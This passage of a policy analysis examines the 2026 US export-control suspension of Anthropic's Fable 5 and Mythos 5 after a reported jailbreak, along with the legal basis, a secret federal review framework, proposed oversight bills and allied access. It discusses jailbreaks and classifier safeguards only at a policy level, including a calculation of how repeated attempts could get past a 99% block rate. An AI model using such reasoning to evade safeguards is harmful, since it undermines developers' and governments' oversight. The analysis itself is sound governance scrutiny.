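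News Anyway's *Legion Lawsuit Over Anthropic Models Tests US Export Control Power* (2026) relayed a report that, four days before the order, the head of UK AISI's red team had spoken of "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. This is second-hand, and the article wrongly claims that Fable 5 was back online by 24 June. Such progress is also compatible with Anthropic's statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak by the end of the month. If the report is accurate, though, that progress would have been a better reason for alarm than the flaws described in Amazon's report.

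### The return of the models

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the shutdown. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, on 26 June that their work had "yielded significant progress" and that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access. The letter did not mention Fable 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

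Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. This makes sense if the government trusted its users, because a jailbreak adds little when a model already has fewer safeguards. But then it is hard to see why the order covered Mythos 5 at all, unless officials distrusted Anthropic's original partners or wanted a say in choosing them.

The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases in the company's own tests. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. The classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

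Someone who keeps trying could still get past a 99% block rate. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and repeated ones may attract attention. Anthropic also says that whatever gets through is too vague to help an attacker.

The new classifier applies to all users, regardless of nationality. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users globally and described no nationality checks. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* noted that it was unclear what Anthropic had done about access by foreign nationals. This suggests that the jailbreak was the real reason for the suspension, and that the government framed the problem as one of foreign access because export control was the power it had.

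Anthropic also made four commitments on 30 June:

- It would give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign staff to help the testers.
- It would quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards for independent testing.
- It would set up teams for joint research with the government and provide computing power for it.
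- It would work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry.

The commitments carry no penalties and give the government no right to stop a release. They also extend nearly two years of earlier cooperation on testing, so they can't be attributed entirely to the order. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove points out that open hostility with the administration could have interfered with the sale. The company also asked for binding rules, as long as they applied equally to every frontier developer.

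### Measuring how serious a jailbreak is

Anthropic complained that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a way to score jailbreaks on four measures. Two concern what an attacker gains, and the other two how soon the jailbreak could cause harm outside a laboratory. The table applies these measures to the June case.

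| Measure | A high score means | The June jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability gain** | The user can do much more than existing tools allow, enough to speed up even an expert | Very low, if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right |
| **Breadth** | The same technique works for many kinds of attack | Apparently low, since the known results were several flaws and one demonstration |
| **Ease of weaponization** | It takes little skill or effort to turn the technique into an attack | Disputed, since the technique seems to have been easy to use but Anthropic called the flaws minor |
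| **Discoverability** | Others can easily find or learn the technique | Fairly high, since Amazon reported it within days and the press soon discussed it |

The draft did not explain how to combine the scores, which could change the result. Suppose a reviewer gives the jailbreak 1 out of 5 for capability gain, 2 for breadth and 4 for each of the other two criteria. Adding the scores gives 11 out of 20, which looks moderately serious. Multiplying them gives 32 out of 625, or about 5%, which looks trivial.

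Multiplying the scores seems more accurate, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new does little harm, however easy it is to use. But the result then depends almost entirely on the score for capability gain. If the reviewer had agreed with Sacks and given it 4 out of 5, the result would have been four times as high. In the June case, the capability gain score rests on Anthropic's own tests, so the measures would help most if someone other than the developer did the scoring.

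Another drawback of measuring capability gain against existing tools is that it does not help a government judge whether the total danger has become too high. As other models improve, a jailbreak of a given strength scores lower each year, even though attackers as a group can do more. The lower score is sensible for deciding whether to withdraw one model, since withdrawal would achieve little.

Anthropic planned to use the scores to decide how quickly to respond. For the worst jailbreaks, such as one that criminals were already using to cripple a power grid, it would start putting temporary defences in place as soon as it confirmed the severity. It also set up a team to watch for reports around the clock. The draft left it to governments to decide when to intervene, but they could use the same scores, for example by acting at once on a high score and asking for a second test of a doubtful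 one.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which BIS can send to tell a single company that it now needs a licence. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new rule. BIS had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler said the letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. The government could therefore impose the restriction more easily than grant a licence.

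Lutnick cited two legal provisions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. One of them, section 744.22 of the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that this rule concerns a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, while the order covered all foreigners. The letter also did not identify any military-intelligence use that the models made possible.

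The government could answer that the rule covers diversion, where an item reaches a forbidden user through someone else. A Russian agency might open an account through a front company in London, much as the Soviet Union got its milling machines through false paperwork. The danger is real, but foreign agencies can use front companies to buy almost anything, so the same argument would let BIS restrict nearly any product everywhere.

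The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of a 2018 export law, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter with 12 questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked whether he had followed the consultation process set out later in the same section and, if not, why he thought he could skip it. They also asked whether other models had the same capability and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted. These were reasonable questions, and a company facing such an order should be told the answers.

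Even if both provisions applied, they allowed BIS to control only exports. When someone in Paris asks Fable 5 a question, a server sends back text, and the weights stay on the server. For a foreign national inside the United States, the rules count something as an export only if it involves a "release" of technology or source code. In 2016 BIS explained that theoretical or potential access is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology.

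According to Harvard Law Review, it is a considerable stretch to treat an answer as a release of the model, because a customer never sees the weights, the model's design or its source code. An employee who can open the weights file probably does receive a release. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to foreigners who use restricted American technology remotely. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, takes this as a sign that the House thought existing law did not cover such use.

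The government could argue that a model's answers can reveal the model, because a rival developer can collect a huge number of them and train its own model on them. This is called distillation, and Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of doing it. But under the export rules, a company can give a foreign employee object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, without making a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can, with a lot of work, reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, an answer shouldn't count as a release of the model just because distillation is possible.

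The comparison is imperfect because the rules contain an exception for object code but none for models, and because distillation may be more practical than reverse engineering. It still favours Anthropic, because a person who receives object code has the whole program, while Anthropic's customers receive only the models' answers.

The government has a better argument if it focuses on the model's answers rather than the model itself. The export rules define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Just Security gives the example of a user in a restricted country who gets an American model to write code for a missile guidance system. The user can read and keep that code, so the developer has clearly released something, even though the weights never moved. The export attorney Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, adds that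 the controls have always covered intangible technology, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist for.

This argument would support an order to withhold particular kinds of answers from foreign users. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and named no controlled items that their answers might help to build. Rozenshtein says that to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop the dangerous answers. The legal case therefore depends on the same disputed facts as the security case.

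Anthropic might also have relied on an exception for widely disseminated software, an argument Harvard Law Review calls plausible. The exception seems a poor fit for a model whose weights no customer has. But it would have created a problem for the government, because if using Fable 5 counts as receiving it, Anthropic had already made it available to the general public, which is close to what the exception protects.

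The government's other legal options were no easier to use. It could have put the models on its list of controlled items, but the category for model weights came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration had rescinded. Sanctions law covers some cloud services, but it bars restrictions on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Rozenshtein called the authority for the order plausible, while Harvard Law Review called it novel and uncertain. The government would probably have had a good case for barring foreign employees from handling the weights, but a weak one for barring foreign customers from asking the models questions.

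### Legion's lawsuit

No court ruled on the order. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for drafting court documents, sued the government in Washington. It had built its product on Fable 5 and employed Canadians who worked from Canada. According to The Next Web (2026), Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction blocking its enforcement in the meantime.

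Legion's strongest argument was that the order went beyond both the export law and the sanctions law. It also argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that losing the model caused "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. The claim of existential harm is harder to believe, since Anthropic's other models still worked. But a small company that loses its best tool while its rivals wait for a better one may never recover its position.

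Legion voluntarily dropped the case within days of the order's withdrawal (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026). One of Legion's lawyers said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026).

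If Legion had continued, the judge might well have dismissed the case as moot because there was nothing left to decide. The D.C. Circuit (2007), the federal appeals court for Washington, did this in an earlier dispute over export licences, after the State Department ended its policy of refusing applications from the company involved. Courts sometimes hear such cases anyway if the government could easily repeat what it did. But an order that lasts 18 days will usually end before a court can rule on it, so the government can use the same power again without knowing whether it is lawful.

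### Acting fast on thin evidence

The order stopped anyone from using the jailbreak on Fable 5 for 18 days, but how much harm that prevented depends on what attackers could have done with other models. In the earlier two-period example, restriction caused a loss of 4 and could prevent damage of 100, so the threshold probability for restricting was 4%. If attackers could do 90% of that damage with other models, restriction could prevent only 10, and the threshold would rise to 40%. If they could do all of it with other models, no probability would be high enough to justify restriction.

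Trying the same tasks on GPT-5.5 was the most useful thing officials could have done on 12 June. A competent team could probably have done this in a day or two, and CAISI already had agreements with the leading developers. If officials didn't run the test, they skipped a quick check before making a very disruptive decision. If they did and Fable 5 proved more dangerous, publishing even a one-sentence result would have answered most of their critics.

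There was also a case for acting quickly. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few customers depended on it. At least six companies had warned officials, who say Anthropic had refused to fix or withdraw the model. If the government had waited and then found a foreign agency using the jailbreak, it would have had trouble explaining the delay.

Short of a shutdown, Anthropic could have sent computer security requests to a weaker model, as it already did with nearly all biology questions. Programmers would have lost some of Fable 5's help for a few weeks, but other users would have kept it. The public accounts don't show whether either side proposed this.

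People who defend computer systems lost the most. The Glasswing partners went without Mythos 5 for two weeks while they had thousands of flaws to check and fix. Foreign partners waited longer, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating to restore their access. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had weakened allies' cyber capabilities. Most ordinary customers lost less because they could still use Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

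Some harms may last longer. Lawfare reports that the Japanese developer Sakana advertised a model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". CEPA, a think tank, argues that Chinese competitors gained ground. Nobody knows how many customers switched because of the order, and Sakana's advertisement doesn't show that any did. But a foreign hospital choosing a model now has to consider that the US government might have it shut down without notice.

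The order also changed how developers see the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit models if they didn't take part. Supporters of stronger oversight may welcome this, since developers have more reason to cooperate. But a developer who declines to join a voluntary scheme now risks an export order issued under no published standard, with little prospect of a court ruling.

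It is also unclear how much politics influenced the order. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking skills, which is hard to explain if those skills were the concern. But the first warning came from an Anthropic investor, and the government lifted the restriction within three weeks. Lutnick may have had good evidence that he couldn't reveal, but his letter gave Anthropic no way to find out whether he did.

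## Unpublished US review of new models, June to October 2026

On 26 June 2026, the day the Commerce Department let some organisations use Mythos 5 again, OpenAI launched a new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand, and that officials had asked for the limited launch. It had also told the government who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" because the company had planned to open the model to everyone. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, quotes both statements.

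Other customers waited about two weeks. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, and AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026) dates the launch to 9 July.

The 30-day period in Executive Order 14409 doesn't explain this delay, because it comes before release to trusted partners. OpenAI's partners already had GPT-5.6 while the public had to wait. The agencies also hadn't finished the framework for such reviews. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that nobody had defined when the review period started, what would justify extending it, or what would happen when it ended.

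### What is on the record

On 17 July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two unnamed people who said the administration was now deciding which companies and other organisations could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made those choices through their own security programmes, Project Glasswing and Daybreak. One person said the government would have to explicitly approve the partners for future launches. A person familiar with Gold Eagle, the new government clearinghouse for fixing software flaws, said it would put the White House in charge of deciding which companies got access.

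A White House official, also unnamed, told CNBC that the government does not approve releases and that decisions on their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". This could be true in a narrow legal sense even if CNBC's sources are right, since a company that agrees to a request has still made its own decision. The order already gives officials some role, since developers and the government are to choose trusted partners together, but CNBC's sources describe a bigger one.

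| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| **OpenAI limited the GPT-5.6 launch at the government's request** | OpenAI's announcement and Altman's post |
| **The government knew who the first partners were** | OpenAI's announcement |
| **The government cleared the broad launch** | An Axios report; the White House denies approving releases |
| **Officials decide who gets new models** | Unnamed sources, which the White House disputes |
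| **The government can punish a developer that doesn't cooperate** | The June export order, and Jeffrey Kessler's remark to Congress about the "tools at our disposal" |

The Center for American Progress argues that the steps together amount to a licensing system, although no single step created one. The law firm HSF Kramer questioned how voluntary a review can be when the government had just used export controls against a developer that had let officials see its model in advance.

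A threat can make a request hard to refuse even if officials probably wouldn't carry it out. Suppose a developer loses 1 unit for each day it delays a launch, but 3 for each day of a shutdown, because by then customers depend on the model. It would lose 13 units from a 13-day delay and 54 from an 18-day shutdown. Refusing the delay would lead to a smaller average loss only if the chance of a shutdown were below 13/54, or about 24%. In reality, the developer wouldn't know in advance how long either would last, and the June order had no end date.

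"De facto licensing" is a fair description of OpenAI's position in June 2026, but it is less clear that the administration had a licensing system. The public evidence is one request that one company granted, and no developer is known to have refused a request and released its model anyway. OpenAI had to wait as a license applicant would, but it lacked the protections of an ordinary licensing system, in which applicants know what to submit and can usually challenge a refusal.

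### The August framework

The order gave agencies until 1 August to finish the framework. On 3 August an official confirmed that it was final and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not say what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

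Three unnamed sources told Axios that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. *Trump's AI Framework Is So Bad* (Masnick, 2026) quotes a Wired report that the administration had invited staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies to hear an overview. Even these companies may not have seen the full text.

In early September Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, for review, and called the process "productive". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* noted that neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results of a review, or even say that one took place. The public therefore knows about the Astra review because Altman mentioned it, and can't check whether the review changed anything.

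The framework was still secret on 13 October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, listed what remained unknown, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. By early December, there was no sign that the White House had published or revised the framework.

### The argument over secrecy

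Secrecy hides the test from developers and foreign spies, and it might keep attackers from learning which models have the abilities that worry officials. A published threshold could also go out of date quickly as models improve.

These are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model on them, but weaker reasons to hide which kind of ability leads to a review. UK AISI has already reported publicly that Mythos Preview completed the institute's simulated network attack. An attacker would learn little more from a published rule that the government reviews models that can do this. Officials can also stay flexible without secrecy by publishing a threshold and revising it later.

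De Mooy accepts that the government should review powerful models before release and that some technical details should stay classified. She cites export control as a precedent. For decades the government published the key lengths and computer speeds that required a licence, but kept its methods of assessment secret. In 1997, for example, a software company could tell from the length of its encryption key which rules applied.

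The encryption rules are a mixed precedent. Companies knew what was allowed, but they built products with weak encryption to stay within the limit. Hacking ability is also much harder to measure than the length of a key, because a model's score depends on how hard the testers try. A published capability threshold would therefore give developers less certainty than the limit on key length did.

De Mooy proposes a simple public screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. Classified tests would then show whether the model is dangerous. Because compute thresholds have known weaknesses, which she acknowledges, officials would also have to look for later changes to a model and update the screen.

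Most of her other proposals would reveal nothing about hacking:

- a maximum length for each review, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power;
- a fixed list of possible outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited release, a short delay to gather evidence, or restriction under a named law;
- a written explanation, with secret details removed, and an appeal to a different authority;
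- yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long it took and what it decided.

A deadline or a yearly count of reviews would probably not help an attacker, so the case for secrecy does not apply to these rules. The administration could have published them in August without revealing its tests. Instead, it seems to have moved toward publishing less. De Mooy cites a report that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models.

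Secrecy also puts small developers at a disadvantage, because they can't plan for rules they haven't seen, while large developers can ask the people who wrote them. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the administration had largely left developers of open-source models out of the August preview, and that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the framework published.

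The choice of trusted partners is even more open to abuse. De Mooy counts roughly 100 approved organisations, with no published criteria for approval. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes a proposal for the government's standards agency, NIST, to publish criteria based on what an organisation does, and for independent research centres to assess the standards used to test models. A water company could then show that it qualifies without anyone revealing how the tests work. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election while refusing it to the Democrats. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but a secret list would make it hard for outsiders to tell.

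### When the government runs out of time

Letting a developer release its model when the deadline passes protects it from endless delay, but it also means that a slow or understaffed reviewer may not finish the review before release. OpenAI's proposal for federal regulation has this weakness. It would require a CAISI evaluation before release, but CAISI could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed the deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments that the strength of such a requirement depends on CAISI's capacity to keep up.

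CAISI has about 30 staff. If companies kept releasing major models at the spring's pace of six in three months, and each review took 30 days, CAISI would have two reviews under way at any time. If all staff worked on these reviews, each would have about 15 people, and even one urgent report of a jailbreak would take people away from both. Setting a deadline without adding staff would mostly lead to unfinished reviews.

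### Rasser's review agency

In July Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American technology policy group, proposed a permanent agency created by law. Rasser argues that Congress must ensure that someone can judge whether a model is dangerous and that someone has clear legal power to act on that judgement. In June the government had doubtful authority and no trusted process for checking Amazon's claim. Rasser adds that the Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs in February. If the courts took the same approach to AI, only a clear law from Congress would give the government reliable power over models.

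The agency would build on CAISI. It would normally review a model for 30 days before release, outside experts would check the results, and the agency would publish written findings. If someone reported a serious danger in a released model, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then impose a temporary order. Independent experts would then check the finding, and the agency would have to issue a written decision within 30 days. The government would bear the burden of proof, companies could go to court, and an order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline.

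The response would depend on the finding.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| **Narrow jailbreak** | The developer fixes it and monitors use |
| **Moderate help to people who misuse the model** | Conditions on release, narrower access, more logging |
| **High-risk ability with safeguards that users can bypass** | Temporary restrictions, controlled access, required fixes |
| **Acute threat to national security** | Emergency order, classified review, involvement of other agencies |

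Under the table, the response to the June case would still have depended heavily on the facts. If Anthropic was right that the jailbreak unlocked only minor help, the company would have had to fix the jailbreak and monitor use, and Fable 5 would have stayed online. If David Sacks was right that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon work, the third row would have applied and the agency could have restricted access at once. Either way, officials would have had to write down which account they thought was correct.

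HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect customers' citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic collects this information, a future order that cuts off only some users may be more practical.

Rasser argues that 72 hours is enough, even though developers test their own models for months, because the agency would only be checking a specific claim about a model it had already examined. This is convincing for a case like June's, where testers needed to run Amazon's technique and try the same tasks on other models. It is less convincing if the danger is new or if the agency has never seen the model, as might be the case with a foreign open-weight model that never went through its review.

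Sacks made a related complaint on the day CNBC's report appeared. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had just unveiled Kimi K3, which CNBC said had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. "This is how you lose the AI race," Sacks wrote, arguing that other countries would not follow American rules. Moonshot published the model's weights on 26 July. General performance is a poor guide to hacking ability, but if Kimi K3 proved as dangerous as Fable and GPT-5.6, a month-long review of an American model would prevent much less harm.

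Rasser thinks a mandatory review would still burden American companies less than the present uncertainty. Much of it could run alongside the testing they already do, and they could plan for it, which nobody could do for the June shutdown. He also expects approval to help them sell abroad. His precedent is FedRAMP, a government security review of cloud services whose approvals many agencies can rely on. However, foreign customers would be free to ignore an American certificate, unlike the American agencies that had to trust FedRAMP.

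### Would the agency serve the companies or the president?

Some critics worry about regulatory capture, in which an agency serves the companies it is supposed to regulate. A few developers would have most of the expertise, and outside evaluators might want business from them. Others fear political control, because CAISI's priorities have changed with the administration and the commerce secretary can dismiss its head at any time.

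Rasser answers that the existing arrangement is already captured. By his account, in June a competitor gave a private report to a cabinet secretary, officials decided the matter in private, and nobody published a record. Amazon's stake in Anthropic gave it a reason not to hurt the company, but the process would have looked the same if Amazon had wanted to.

He would give the agency's leaders fixed terms that end in different years, limit them from moving into industry jobs, and fund the agency from taxes instead of company fees. The agency would have to publish unclassified findings and use several competing evaluators. Congress's auditors would review its work, and the law would expire unless Congress renewed it.

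These measures would probably help, but Rasser goes too far in claiming that any risk of capture would be strictly smaller than it is now. A captured agency could favour one company in every review for years, whereas an informal process can favour it in one case. Competing evaluators might also win customers by being lenient, so someone other than the developer should choose and pay them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* recommends that the government approve private evaluators and keep the power to act when they fail.

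Fixed terms for the agency's leaders would offer little protection if the courts let a president dismiss them anyway. A duty to publish reasons and a right to go to court depend less on who runs the agency, and Congress could require both without creating an agency.

The agency would also need more money. Rasser puts CAISI's total funding since 2024 at about $30 million, and cites an estimate that a properly equipped centre would need $84 million a year. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* praises the quality of CAISI's evaluations but calls the agency's funding "precarious".

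### Federal bills

Congress had a broad proposal before Rasser wrote. On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act for public comment (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). It included audits of the leading developers twice a year. Kelley reported that it would also override state AI laws for three years (*Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times (*Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026).

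In July a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, took up the parts on frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their most advanced models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI models are escaping their cages*).

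Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the emergency powers in both bills. The table compares them with the existing order and the earlier draft.

| | Trigger | Timing | Remedy | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Executive Order 14409** | Classified cyber threshold | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | None under the order itself | In force, with the framework unpublished |
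| **Great American AI Act** | Training compute above 10^26 FLOP | Audits twice a year | Audits and published safety information | Not law; the FRONTIER Act draws on it |
| **FRONTIER Act** | For an emergency order, "an imminent catastrophic risk" | Continuing safety assessments; emergency order when the commerce secretary finds such a risk | Suspending or restricting a model's development, release or internal use | Introduced; Trahan is rewriting it |
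| **AI Kill Switch Act** | Certain catastrophic incidents that an AI system causes | After the incident | Shutdown ordered by the homeland security secretary | Introduced |

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power is the closest to Rasser's. It would let the government act before anyone was hurt, but only if a high threshold were met. The June jailbreak, as Anthropic described it, would probably not have met that threshold. The AI Kill Switch Act's shutdown power would apply only after a model had caused a catastrophe, though the developer would by then have a working way to switch the model off.

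Crowell & Moring's summary mentions neither a time limit on the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders nor a special appeal. Companies can usually challenge a federal agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, but decisions made under the 2018 export law are exempt from that act's rules on court review. If Congress didn't copy this exemption, a new law could give a developer a better chance in court than Anthropic had in June, even without a special appeal. A time limit would still matter, because a model can be out of date before a judge rules.

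Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much broader ban in September. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency existed. One criterion in its definition of superintelligence is the ability to get into secured systems without permission. Mythos Preview could already do this on a practice network, so the bill might affect systems that few people would call superintelligent. Senator Mark Warner has suggested a milder approach, in which NIST would lead a process to test and verify models.

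Obernolte still hoped to pass the summer's legislation before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, according to a late-November report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them. The legislation would make CAISI permanent by law and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, more than the $84 million estimate.

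By then Trahan was preparing for a Democratic majority. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her new version of the FRONTIER Act would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require developers to disclose their use of AI to build new models with little human involvement, and to submit that use to audits. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

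In November, Democrats won majorities of at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but the Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate. If Trump vetoed the bill, Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. Any law on reviewing models in 2027 will therefore need Republican votes, and probably the president's signature.

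## Allied governments seek access and common tests, June to August 2026

Other governments had no say in how Washington reviewed new models, even though the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut off their citizens and companies too. Some had felt left out since April, when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview mostly to American organisations. Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană cere acces la Inteligenţa Artificială avansată* reported in May that several American banks had the model, and that Joachim Nagel, head of Germany's central bank, wanted every institution to get it to keep competition fair. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* reported that no European bank had it in mid-June.

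A bank in Frankfurt can benefit when a bank in New York uses such a model to find a flaw in an operating system they share, because the maker can then fix it for everyone. But nobody in New York will check the payment software that the Frankfurt bank wrote itself. Flaws in that software will remain until the bank finds them with a weaker tool or an attacker finds them first. A break-in at the Frankfurt bank could also disrupt the American banks that trade with it.

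The European Commission responded to the order within two days. Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) reported its statement that export controls "should not be discriminatory". StartupCafe's *Comisia Europeană analizează efectele deciziei Anthropic* (2026) adds that the Commission was worried about discrimination against America's partners and allies. In fact, a large part of the problem was that the order treated all foreigners alike, putting a German engineer in the same legal position as a Russian intelligence officer.

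### The "trusted partners" scheme at the G7

The G7 leaders met in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June. Three unnamed diplomats told Reuters that the leaders had discussed letting a limited number of "trusted partners" use American frontier models despite the ban. Delegates raised the idea mainly with Lutnick, the commerce secretary. One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies. The reports didn't specify which models the scheme would cover or how a partner would qualify.

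The leaders published nothing about it. In its one paragraph on frontier AI, the G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026) asks finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the opportunities and risks, and a group of cyber experts to share more information "as appropriate". The statement also calls on all countries to avoid "arbitrary export restrictions", but that passage is about energy and trade during the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz. An ally that quoted it against the June order would be taking it out of context.

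Bitter (2026) reports in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that the leaders also agreed on common standards for assessing AI models. But the words he quotes come from the G7's *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (2026) and concern only children's safety. The leaders made no such promise about models that are good at hacking.

Macron, the summit's host, claimed more than was in the text. In *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* (2026), he said the leaders had agreed to build a platform where democracies would set common standards for frontier models, and that ministers would finalise it in September. He thought it a "good thing" that American officials saw the danger but called their response "strictly nationalist", according to an Associated Press story carried by WOKV.

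Company executives at the summit lunch discussed a similar forum, which OpenAI's Sam Altman had suggested. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* reported that Chris Lehane, an OpenAI official, hoped common standards would help secure "continued access to the frontier models". OpenAI would profit from keeping its foreign markets open, but its customers abroad also wanted to keep their access. A standards forum would give its members some influence over the rules, while the trusted-partners scheme would give partners an exemption that Washington could withdraw.

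The United States lifted its controls on 30 June, which removed the need for exemptions. By September the administration had its own "trusted partner" programme, which gave companies early access to unreleased models, but The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described widespread uncertainty about it outside the government. The G7 does not appear to have published criteria for a scheme of its own by the end of October. Its digital ministers met online on 20 October and discussed a high-level group to coordinate their work on frontier models. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) notes that the chair's statement listed the group only as an option.

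### What Europe, Britain and the Emirates wanted

The Commission had been asking Anthropic about Mythos since the spring. On 7 May, after four or five meetings, its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that access was not the only issue, because EU law already let the Commission respond to the risks. Report's *ЕК усиливает давление на Anthropic из-за отсутствия доступа к ИИ Mythos* (2026) added that from August the Commission's AI Office would be able to demand access to models. That power may be limited, because the AI Act covers models that companies put on the EU market, so a developer that withholds a model from Europe may also put it out of the AI Office's reach.

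OpenAI offered the EU its GPT-5.5-Cyber model in May. Anthropic said it needed the US government's permission to share Mythos, according to Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos*. In early June, ten days before the order, the Commission welcomed only "potential future access", despite that headline.

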